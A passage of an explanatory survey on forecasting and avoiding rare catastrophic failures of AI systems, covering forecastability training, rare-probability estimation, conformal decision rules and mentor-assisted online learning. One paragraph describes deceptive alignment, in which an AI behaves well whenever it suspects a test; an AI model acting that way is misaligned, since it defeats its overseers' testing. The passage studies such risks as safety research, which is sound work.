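In each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the highest scores in the test set and measure how far it misses the highest scores in the other set. The training loss, which they call the forecastability loss, is a weighted sum of these squared errors:

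$$\sum_j w_j\big(\text{forecast}_j-\text{actual}_j\big)^2$$

A model could reduce this loss by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block the part of each update that would raise a risk score, and penalise changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

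One experiment used a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. Highly effective attacks made up only 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold. Training directly to reduce leaks instead lowered the highest leak probability by about as much but reduced the forecast error less than 6-fold, so making a model safer doesn't necessarily make its remaining risk predictable.

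In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training, which aimed only to improve the agent's performance. After a further statistical correction to the forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training. Because these figures are for squared error, a 14-fold reduction means that the typical error fell to about a quarter of its former size.

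The method worked less well on the toxic prompts. In the first attempts, the models stopped giving sensible replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error 3.2-fold. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

The training data must contain the rare dangerous cases, even though the later test sets don't. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who has one very large collection of cases and needs reliable forecasts from many small tests. It doesn't protect against a kind of failure that is missing from the large collection too.

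### Estimating the risk without finding a bad input

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. One reason is deceptive alignment, in which a harmful AI system behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system might pass every test people can devise. But if it occasionally misjudged whether it was being tested, it would have a small chance of misbehaving, though probably a much higher one than a harmless system would. The estimate would only need to be accurate enough to tell the two systems apart.

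Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of a network to be active at once, and each is active for 1 input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$. Sampling could not measure a probability this small, but someone who understood the network could calculate it.

The Center's proposal is to start with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate how each layer of the network transforms it. A simple version treats the distribution of the network's internal values as a bell curve, tracking only their averages and how they vary together. The result at the last layer is an estimated probability of catastrophe.

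The Center also described serious flaws in this approach. If one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the two answers agree, they always will. But an estimate that does not retain how the first answer was computed treats the two as separate coin tosses and puts the probability of agreement at one half. The method also needs a reliable detector of catastrophes and a realistic description of the inputs. In 2024, the Center acknowledged that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

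*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on small language models and found that importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced them, so it estimated their probability as zero. A method from the earlier study, which recombines parts of the model's internal values from different inputs, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

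Parulekar and Liu proposed a third method, based on multilevel splitting. It keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the rare output, copies and varies them, and repeats this with a stricter standard each time. If a tenth of the states pass at each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is $(1/10)^9$, or one in a billion. This method had less bias than recombination and was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

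Parulekar and Liu suggest that a cautious safety auditor may prefer a method that overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum argue against relying on this bias because its size varies with the shape of the tail. They recommend adding a deliberate margin to an accurate forecast instead. Their advice seems better when an accurate forecast is available, because an auditor can state and adjust the margin.

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center reported its first clear success in beating random sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method tracks averages, joint variation and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. According to the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random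 MLPs*, the basic technique dates from 2022, and the researchers improved it after making it their goal to beat random sampling.

For rare events, the method used about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs. With that many inputs, random sampling does worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The new method's typical error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than that, and it remained better than every alternative tested until the probability was almost 10,000 times smaller.

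This result matters for training because a calculated probability can include a dangerous event that ordinary gradient descent may never encounter. Wu and colleagues trained a small network this way to imitate a random network, but it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. Their accuracy guarantees hold only for random networks, and the method doesn't account for the structure a network gains through training. It is still unknown whether a similar method can work for a trained language model.

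### Putting a rare event into the training objective

Even with a good way to estimate a rare probability, minimising it can be difficult. *Safe Start* studies objectives of the form

$$\min_w\; f(w)+c\,p(w)$$

where $f$ is the ordinary average loss, $p$ measures the extreme risk and $c$ sets its weight. The two terms balance only if $c$ is roughly $1/p$ at the best solution, so a rarer event needs a larger weight.

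Importance sampling can make the estimate of $p$ more accurate, but a good sampling distribution depends on the model, which changes throughout training. The usual approach is to redesign the distribution at every step, as if the current model were final. *Safe Start* shows that this may not be enough, because a small change in the model can change the rare-event term enormously.

The paper's example is the search for an extreme threshold of a bell curve, the same kind of threshold $t$ that CVaR training has to find. Suppose the target is the value that only 1 in 100,000 draws exceed, which is about 4.26. The slope of the objective is

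$$1-\frac{P(Z>t)}{0.00001}$$

At $t=0$, half of all draws exceed the threshold, so the slope is about −50,000. Above the target, the slope is never more than 1. With a step size of 0.0001, the first step jumps from 0 to about 5.0, and each later step moves back by less than 0.0001, so returning to the target takes more than 7,000 steps. A smaller step size avoids the jump but makes progress slow from the start, and a much larger one sends the search far past the target.

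The solution is to start with a model whose extreme risk is already low and relax it gradually. In the example, any starting threshold at or above the target is safe. The search also needs importance sampling or something similar. Starting from a threshold of 10, ordinary sampling needed 10,000 times as many cases per step to be as stable as the improved version.

An engineer could apply the same idea to the alarm by starting with a policy that alarms too often and gradually reducing the false alarms. This requires a simulator that produces realistic failures, so someone must already know what kinds of failure to simulate.

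## What should a deployed system do when it is unsure and a mistake cannot be undone?

A system that is unsure can choose an action acceptable under every outcome it can't rule out, or it can ask for help. Chow's rule for abstaining works only if the system's probabilities are accurate. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee even when those probabilities are wrong, but it holds only on average across cases and is weakest for very rare outcomes. A system that keeps learning after deployment can't safely find out by trial and error which actions are disastrous.

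### How conformal prediction works

A prediction set is a list of outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 99%. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the output of any model. Let α be the share of cases in which the set may miss the true outcome. The most common version takes four steps:

1. Train a model, and keep $n$ labelled cases out of the training data for calibration.
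2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true outcome.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, put every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold into the set.

Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration X-rays and chooses an α of 1%. The threshold is the 990th lowest score. If that score is 0.98, the set for a new patient contains every condition the model gives a probability of at least 2%. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 96% for normal lungs, 3% for pneumonia and 1% for Covid-19, the set is {normal, pneumonia}.

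*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof. If the new case comes from the same source as the $n$ calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. With 999 calibration cases, it has a 99% chance of falling in the first 990 of the 1,000 places. The exact condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information.

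This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. A poor model has high scores on the calibration cases, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A prediction set doesn't show how likely each outcome in it is, so a doctor who has only the set can't calculate expected utility. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that worst-case reasoning is therefore a natural choice. The max-min rule chooses the action whose lowest utility over the set is highest.

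*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) uses the following utilities in an experiment on chest X-rays. The table leaves out a fourth condition, lung opacity.

| Outcome | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Covid-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst case over {normal, pneumonia} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

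For the patient above, the max-min choice is more tests, which guarantees a utility of at least 4 if the set contains the true condition. If the set were {normal}, the choice would be no action. If it were {pneumonia, Covid-19}, the choice would again be more tests, with a guaranteed utility of at least 7.

Kiyani and colleagues proved that this rule is optimal for a particular goal. The decision-maker chooses a policy $a(x)$ together with a promised utility $\nu(x)$ for each case $x$, and wants the highest average promise that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

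$$\max_{a,\,\nu}\;\mathbb{E}[\nu(X)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(u(a(X),Y)\ge\nu(X)\big)\ge1-\alpha$$

The best policy for this goal is always a max-min rule over some prediction set. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a short proof for a single case with known probabilities. If the true outcome is in the set, the chosen action's utility can't be below its worst value over the set, so this guarantee holds at least as often as the set contains the truth. Conversely, every action has a highest utility $v$ that it reaches with probability $1-\alpha$. The outcomes for which it reaches $v$ form a prediction set with the required coverage, and the action's worst case over that set is at least $v$. Searching over all sets with this coverage therefore finds the highest utility that any action can guarantee with probability $1-\alpha$.

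The best set depends on the utilities as well as the probabilities. In the example, adding Covid-19 to {normal, pneumonia} leaves the guaranteed utility at 4, because ordering more tests has a utility of 8 if the patient has Covid-19. The method Kiyani and colleagues propose also uses more of the permitted misses on patients for whom covering another outcome would reduce the guaranteed utility the most.

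In one experiment, a policy that maximised expected utility using calibrated probabilities took no action for more than 60% of patients with Covid-19. At α = 2%, the max-min policy reduced this to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%.

Much of this difference may come from the utilities. For a patient with a 60% chance of normal lungs and a 40% chance of Covid-19, the expected utility is 6.0 for no action and 5.6 for more tests. Few doctors would send such a patient home, which suggests the table understates the harm of missing an infection. Correcting the table would make the expected-utility policy more careful too. If the table were right, the max-min policy would give up average utility for a guarantee that the patients might not want.

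### Losses outside the set

Kiyani and colleagues maximise a form of value-at-risk, which does not measure how large the losses are in the remaining fraction α of cases.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimise expected loss instead. They assume that the set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and that nature may otherwise choose the worst distribution. If $\ell_{\text{in}}(a)$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}(a)$ are the largest losses of action $a$ inside and outside the set, its worst expected loss is

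$$\ell_{\text{in}}(a)+\alpha\,\max\big(\ell_{\text{out}}(a)-\ell_{\text{in}}(a),\,0\big)$$

The worst case puts probability α, the most allowed, on the worst outcome outside the set and the rest on the worst outcome inside it. Suppose the alarm system has the set {healthy} and α is 1%. Staying silent has no loss inside the set and a loss of 1,000 outside it, so its worst expected loss is 10. Sounding the alarm has a worst expected loss of 1. Under the max-min rule, the system stays silent. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, it sounds the alarm unless α is below 1 in 1,000, which is almost exactly the threshold set by the alarm's losses.

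They repeated the X-ray experiment with two sets of losses, one derived from the original utilities and one that multiplied the loss for most of the severe mistakes by ten. With the original losses, the two rules behaved much alike when applied to the same ordinary conformal sets. With the higher losses, the max-min policy of Kiyani and colleagues did much worse as α grew, while the new method almost eliminated the worst mistakes and had nearly as low an average loss as a policy that treated calibrated probabilities as correct.

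By the formula, when the set is {normal}, ordering more tests has a loss of 6, while taking no action has a worst expected loss of 10α with the original losses and 100α with the higher ones. This is why the new rule switches to more tests only above α = 60% with the original losses, but above 6% with the higher ones.

Someone still has to estimate the worst loss outside the set. The formula also requires coverage to hold for each kind of patient separately, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average.

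### Who bears the misses?

A system can meet an average guarantee even when one of its actions is dangerous. Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients with α at 1% and operates on 100 of them. All 100 operations could go worse than promised without breaking the guarantee, as long as the promises hold for everyone else.

Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\alpha$ among the cases that receive each action. This is difficult because changing the prediction sets changes which patients get which action, and so changes the groups the guarantee must cover. Their method adjusts a separate threshold for each action. In two experiments, it lowered the miss rate for individual actions while keeping utility competitive. However, it can be too cautious near the boundary between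 a specialised treatment and a safe default, where it may enlarge the prediction set or choose the default even when the treatment would have been better.

For rare, severe outcomes, a guarantee for each action may not be enough. A hospital could send home every patient who has Covid-19 and still keep its promise to 99% of the patients it sends home, as long as those with Covid-19 make up only 1% of that group. Protecting them requires a guarantee for each true condition, which Kiyani and colleagues mention as a direction for later work. Such a guarantee needs enough calibration cases of the rare condition.

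A patient's outcome also depends on the treatment, so one set of outcomes may not fit every action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the max-min rule by giving each action its own prediction set. For example, surgery and medication would each have a set of plausible results, and the rule would compare the worst result in each set.

### How rare a miss can 1,000 cases certify?

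The threshold in step 3 exists only if α is at least $1/(n+1)$. For smaller α, the required position in the ranking is beyond the last calibration score, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and returns every possible outcome. This satisfies the guarantee, but *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the result as "of no practical utility" and notes that regulators often ask for such extreme levels. To predict a flood level with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year, this method would need 9,999 years of records.

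With 1,000 calibration cases, the smallest useful α is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That is just small enough for the alarm when a missed failure has a loss of 1,000. If that loss were a million, staying silent on the set {healthy} would require an α below one in a million, and so about a million calibration cases.

Even this overstates what a single calibration sample can show, because the guarantee also averages over all the samples the hospital might have drawn. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the coverage obtained from one sample has a variance of at most about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$ around its target when scores have no ties. With 1,000 cases and the smallest useful α, the chance that the true miss rate is above 0.1% can be as high as 37%, and the chance that it is above 0.3% can be as high as 5%. The 5% bound is the rule of three again, so certifying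 a rare miss rate takes about as many calibration cases as ordinary testing would.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the deployment distribution changes. Suppose a hospital's prediction sets omit the correct diagnosis for half of its Covid-19 patients and for no one else. When 1% of patients have Covid-19, the overall miss rate is 0.5%. If a wave raises that share to 30%, the miss rate rises to 15% with the same model and threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that the calibration scores must be representative of those seen at deployment.

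### Why learning algorithms assume that mistakes are recoverable

Calibration uses the system's mistakes on old cases, where nobody acted on its answers, but an online learner has to act while it learns. Theorists usually judge such a learner by its regret, which here means its total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds. They usually want regret to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds does very well on this measure, so regret is the wrong measure if any one of those mistakes would have closed the company.

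Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that most learning algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour and see what works. This is reasonable for choosing advertisements, but not for a surgical robot, whose mistakes can permanently harm a patient.

The assumption that mistakes are recoverable can be easy to miss. Some theories assume that the learner returns to its starting point after each episode, and others that it can always get back to any earlier situation. A third approach compares the learner with the best policy only in the situations the learner reached.

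The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows what is wrong with the third approach. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no algorithm can tell them apart in advance without outside information. A learner that picks the wrong action has almost no regret by that approach's definition, because every action is equally good once it is in Hell. But its regret is almost the largest possible when compared with a policy that went to Heaven.

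### Searching for catastrophes before they happen

In Christiano's 2016 model of catastrophes, the outside information comes from a judge. Before each real episode, the judge can decide whether any imagined sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic, but there is no time to consult the judge during the episode. A sequence is catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to cope with them.

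With unlimited access to the judge, the learning procedure is simple:

1. Search all possible environments for one in which the current system causes a catastrophe.
2. If there is one, add the sequence to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain and search again.
3. When the search finds nothing, run the real episode.

A competent learner needs to repeat the second step only a limited number of times. The search is the hard part, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially. Christiano's practical substitute is a second system rewarded for steering the first into a catastrophe. If the second system fails within a fixed number of attempts, the real episode goes ahead. This is a form of adversarial training, which he thought had serious problems and couldn't work alone.

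The judge can also fail, because a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wanted the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that was more competent than the system in training. The commenter who doubted that any policy could be safe in every environment suggested either limiting what the environment can do or judging the system's decisions instead of only their results. Another commenter wondered whether the research was necessary, since a system that accepts correction from people might know enough to avoid catastrophes even if it wasn't very capable. This commenter still supported the research in case it gave stronger guarantees.

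Later versions of the model are bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options. The first of these versions has an exploration phase, where catastrophes happen only in simulation or on paper, followed by deployment. Each option's score is its reward minus $C/\tau$, where $C$ is its probability of catastrophe and $\tau$ is the tolerated risk. If $\tau$ is one in a million, scores can be as low as minus a million, and the number of trials a standard algorithm needs grows with the square of the range of scores.

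The proposed solution samples more often from cases that people suspect are dangerous and caps the penalty. The number of trials then no longer depends on $\tau$. But the guess about which cases are dangerous must give every truly dangerous case a reasonable share of the samples, which is a demanding requirement. One commenter thought the result was much like repeatedly testing each option on the suspected cases, and recommended using the simplest algorithm that did so.

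The second version drops the separate phases. An adversary chooses the cases, and the learner decides in each round whether to explore safely or act. The learner needs estimates of how often to check for catastrophes. These estimates must never be too low, and their total can be too high by at most a constant factor. Over $T$ rounds, regret and the number of exploratory rounds both grow in proportion to $T^{5/6}$, which is 100,000 for a million rounds if the constant is 1. Both versions assume that at least one option is always safe, which may be true for a system that can switch itself off but isn't for a car travelling at speed.

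### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace the judge with a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system and can take over. In each round, the system sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. If $\mu_t$ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before, then the chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

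$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the action taken.

Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of survival minus the system's. The aim is for both total regret and the share of rounds in which the system asks for help to approach zero as deployments get longer. The system never observes $\mu_t$, because people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The mentor's answers would be useless for new inputs without some assumption about similarity. Plaut and colleagues make an assumption they call local generalization. If the mentor's action for an earlier input $x'$ is applied to a new input $x$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$ from the chance with the mentor's own action for $x$, where $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the inputs and $L$ is a constant.

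Even with this assumption, any algorithm whose share of mentor queries shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe on some problems where the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, and $L$ is 1. Then at least 9,000 sections have no query. If the system guesses in each of those, it will choose the dangerous action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

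### When the mentor's policy is learnable

The system can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class qualifies if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force a good learner to make. A finite VC dimension, which is a weaker limit on the class's complexity, is also enough if the inputs come from a distribution that isn't too concentrated.

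The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues propose keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor for help at random from time to time and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It also asks for help whenever the current input is unfamiliar, meaning too far from every earlier query in which the mentor took the action that the system is about to take.

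Suppose a system for monitoring machines is about to stay silent at a sensor reading of 0.505, and the mentor stayed silent at 0.500. If $L$ is 0.1, the risk from staying silent is at most 0.0005 higher than the mentor's. At a reading of 0.8, with no similar example of silence, the system asks the mentor. The weights limit how many mistakes the system makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. With both, total regret goes to zero as the number of planned rounds grows, because in a longer deployment the system needs a closer match to a past example before it acts without asking.

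This approach covers a gap in conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds only on average and so allows confident errors on unusual inputs. But the system can only match its mentor. A mentor with a small chance of causing a catastrophe in every round will probably cause one in a long enough deployment, and a system with no regret relative to that mentor could do just as badly. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to build a dangerous application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

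### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model covers only avoiding catastrophe, but a useful system also has to do its job. The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues adds an ordinary reward and lets each action affect which situations arise later, including ones from which the system cannot return. Regret now measures how far the system's total reward falls short of what the mentor would have received from the same starting point. A system that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven therefore adds to its regret in every later round.

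The proof splits regret into the loss from being in worse situations than the mentor would have reached and the loss from acting worse than the mentor in those situations. If the total risk of departing from the mentor's path is at most $R$, the first part is at most about $T\times R$, since each round's reward is at most 1. The second part is also small. An algorithm that drives $R$ to zero as $T$ grows therefore has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so the algorithm that avoids catastrophe also earns almost as much reward per round as the mentor.

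This appears to be the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of possible situations with no resets. Earlier results with mentors, including one by Kosoy in 2019, assumed a finite number of situations, so a system could eventually ask about every one. Kosoy's result does have the advantage that the mentor must always act safely but only needs to choose the best action some of the time, and the system can eventually outperform the mentor.

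The 2025 guarantee is weak when inputs have many features. With $n$ features, the number of queries grows in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and the bound on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table uses constants of 1 and omits logarithms.

| Features | Queries in a million rounds | Increase in rounds needed to halve the risk bound |
|---|---|---|
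| 1 | 3% of rounds | 16 times |
| 10 | 53% of rounds | 4 million times |
| 100 | 93% of rounds | more than $10^{60}$ times |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the system examples before deployment could greatly reduce the number of queries, because it would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

Similarity is the more difficult assumption. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart. The system doesn't need to be given $L$ or the details of the measure, but it does need exact distances to its earlier queries. In practice, this requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. If the detector misses the feature that makes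 a case dangerous, the system will treat the case as familiar and won't ask the mentor for help.
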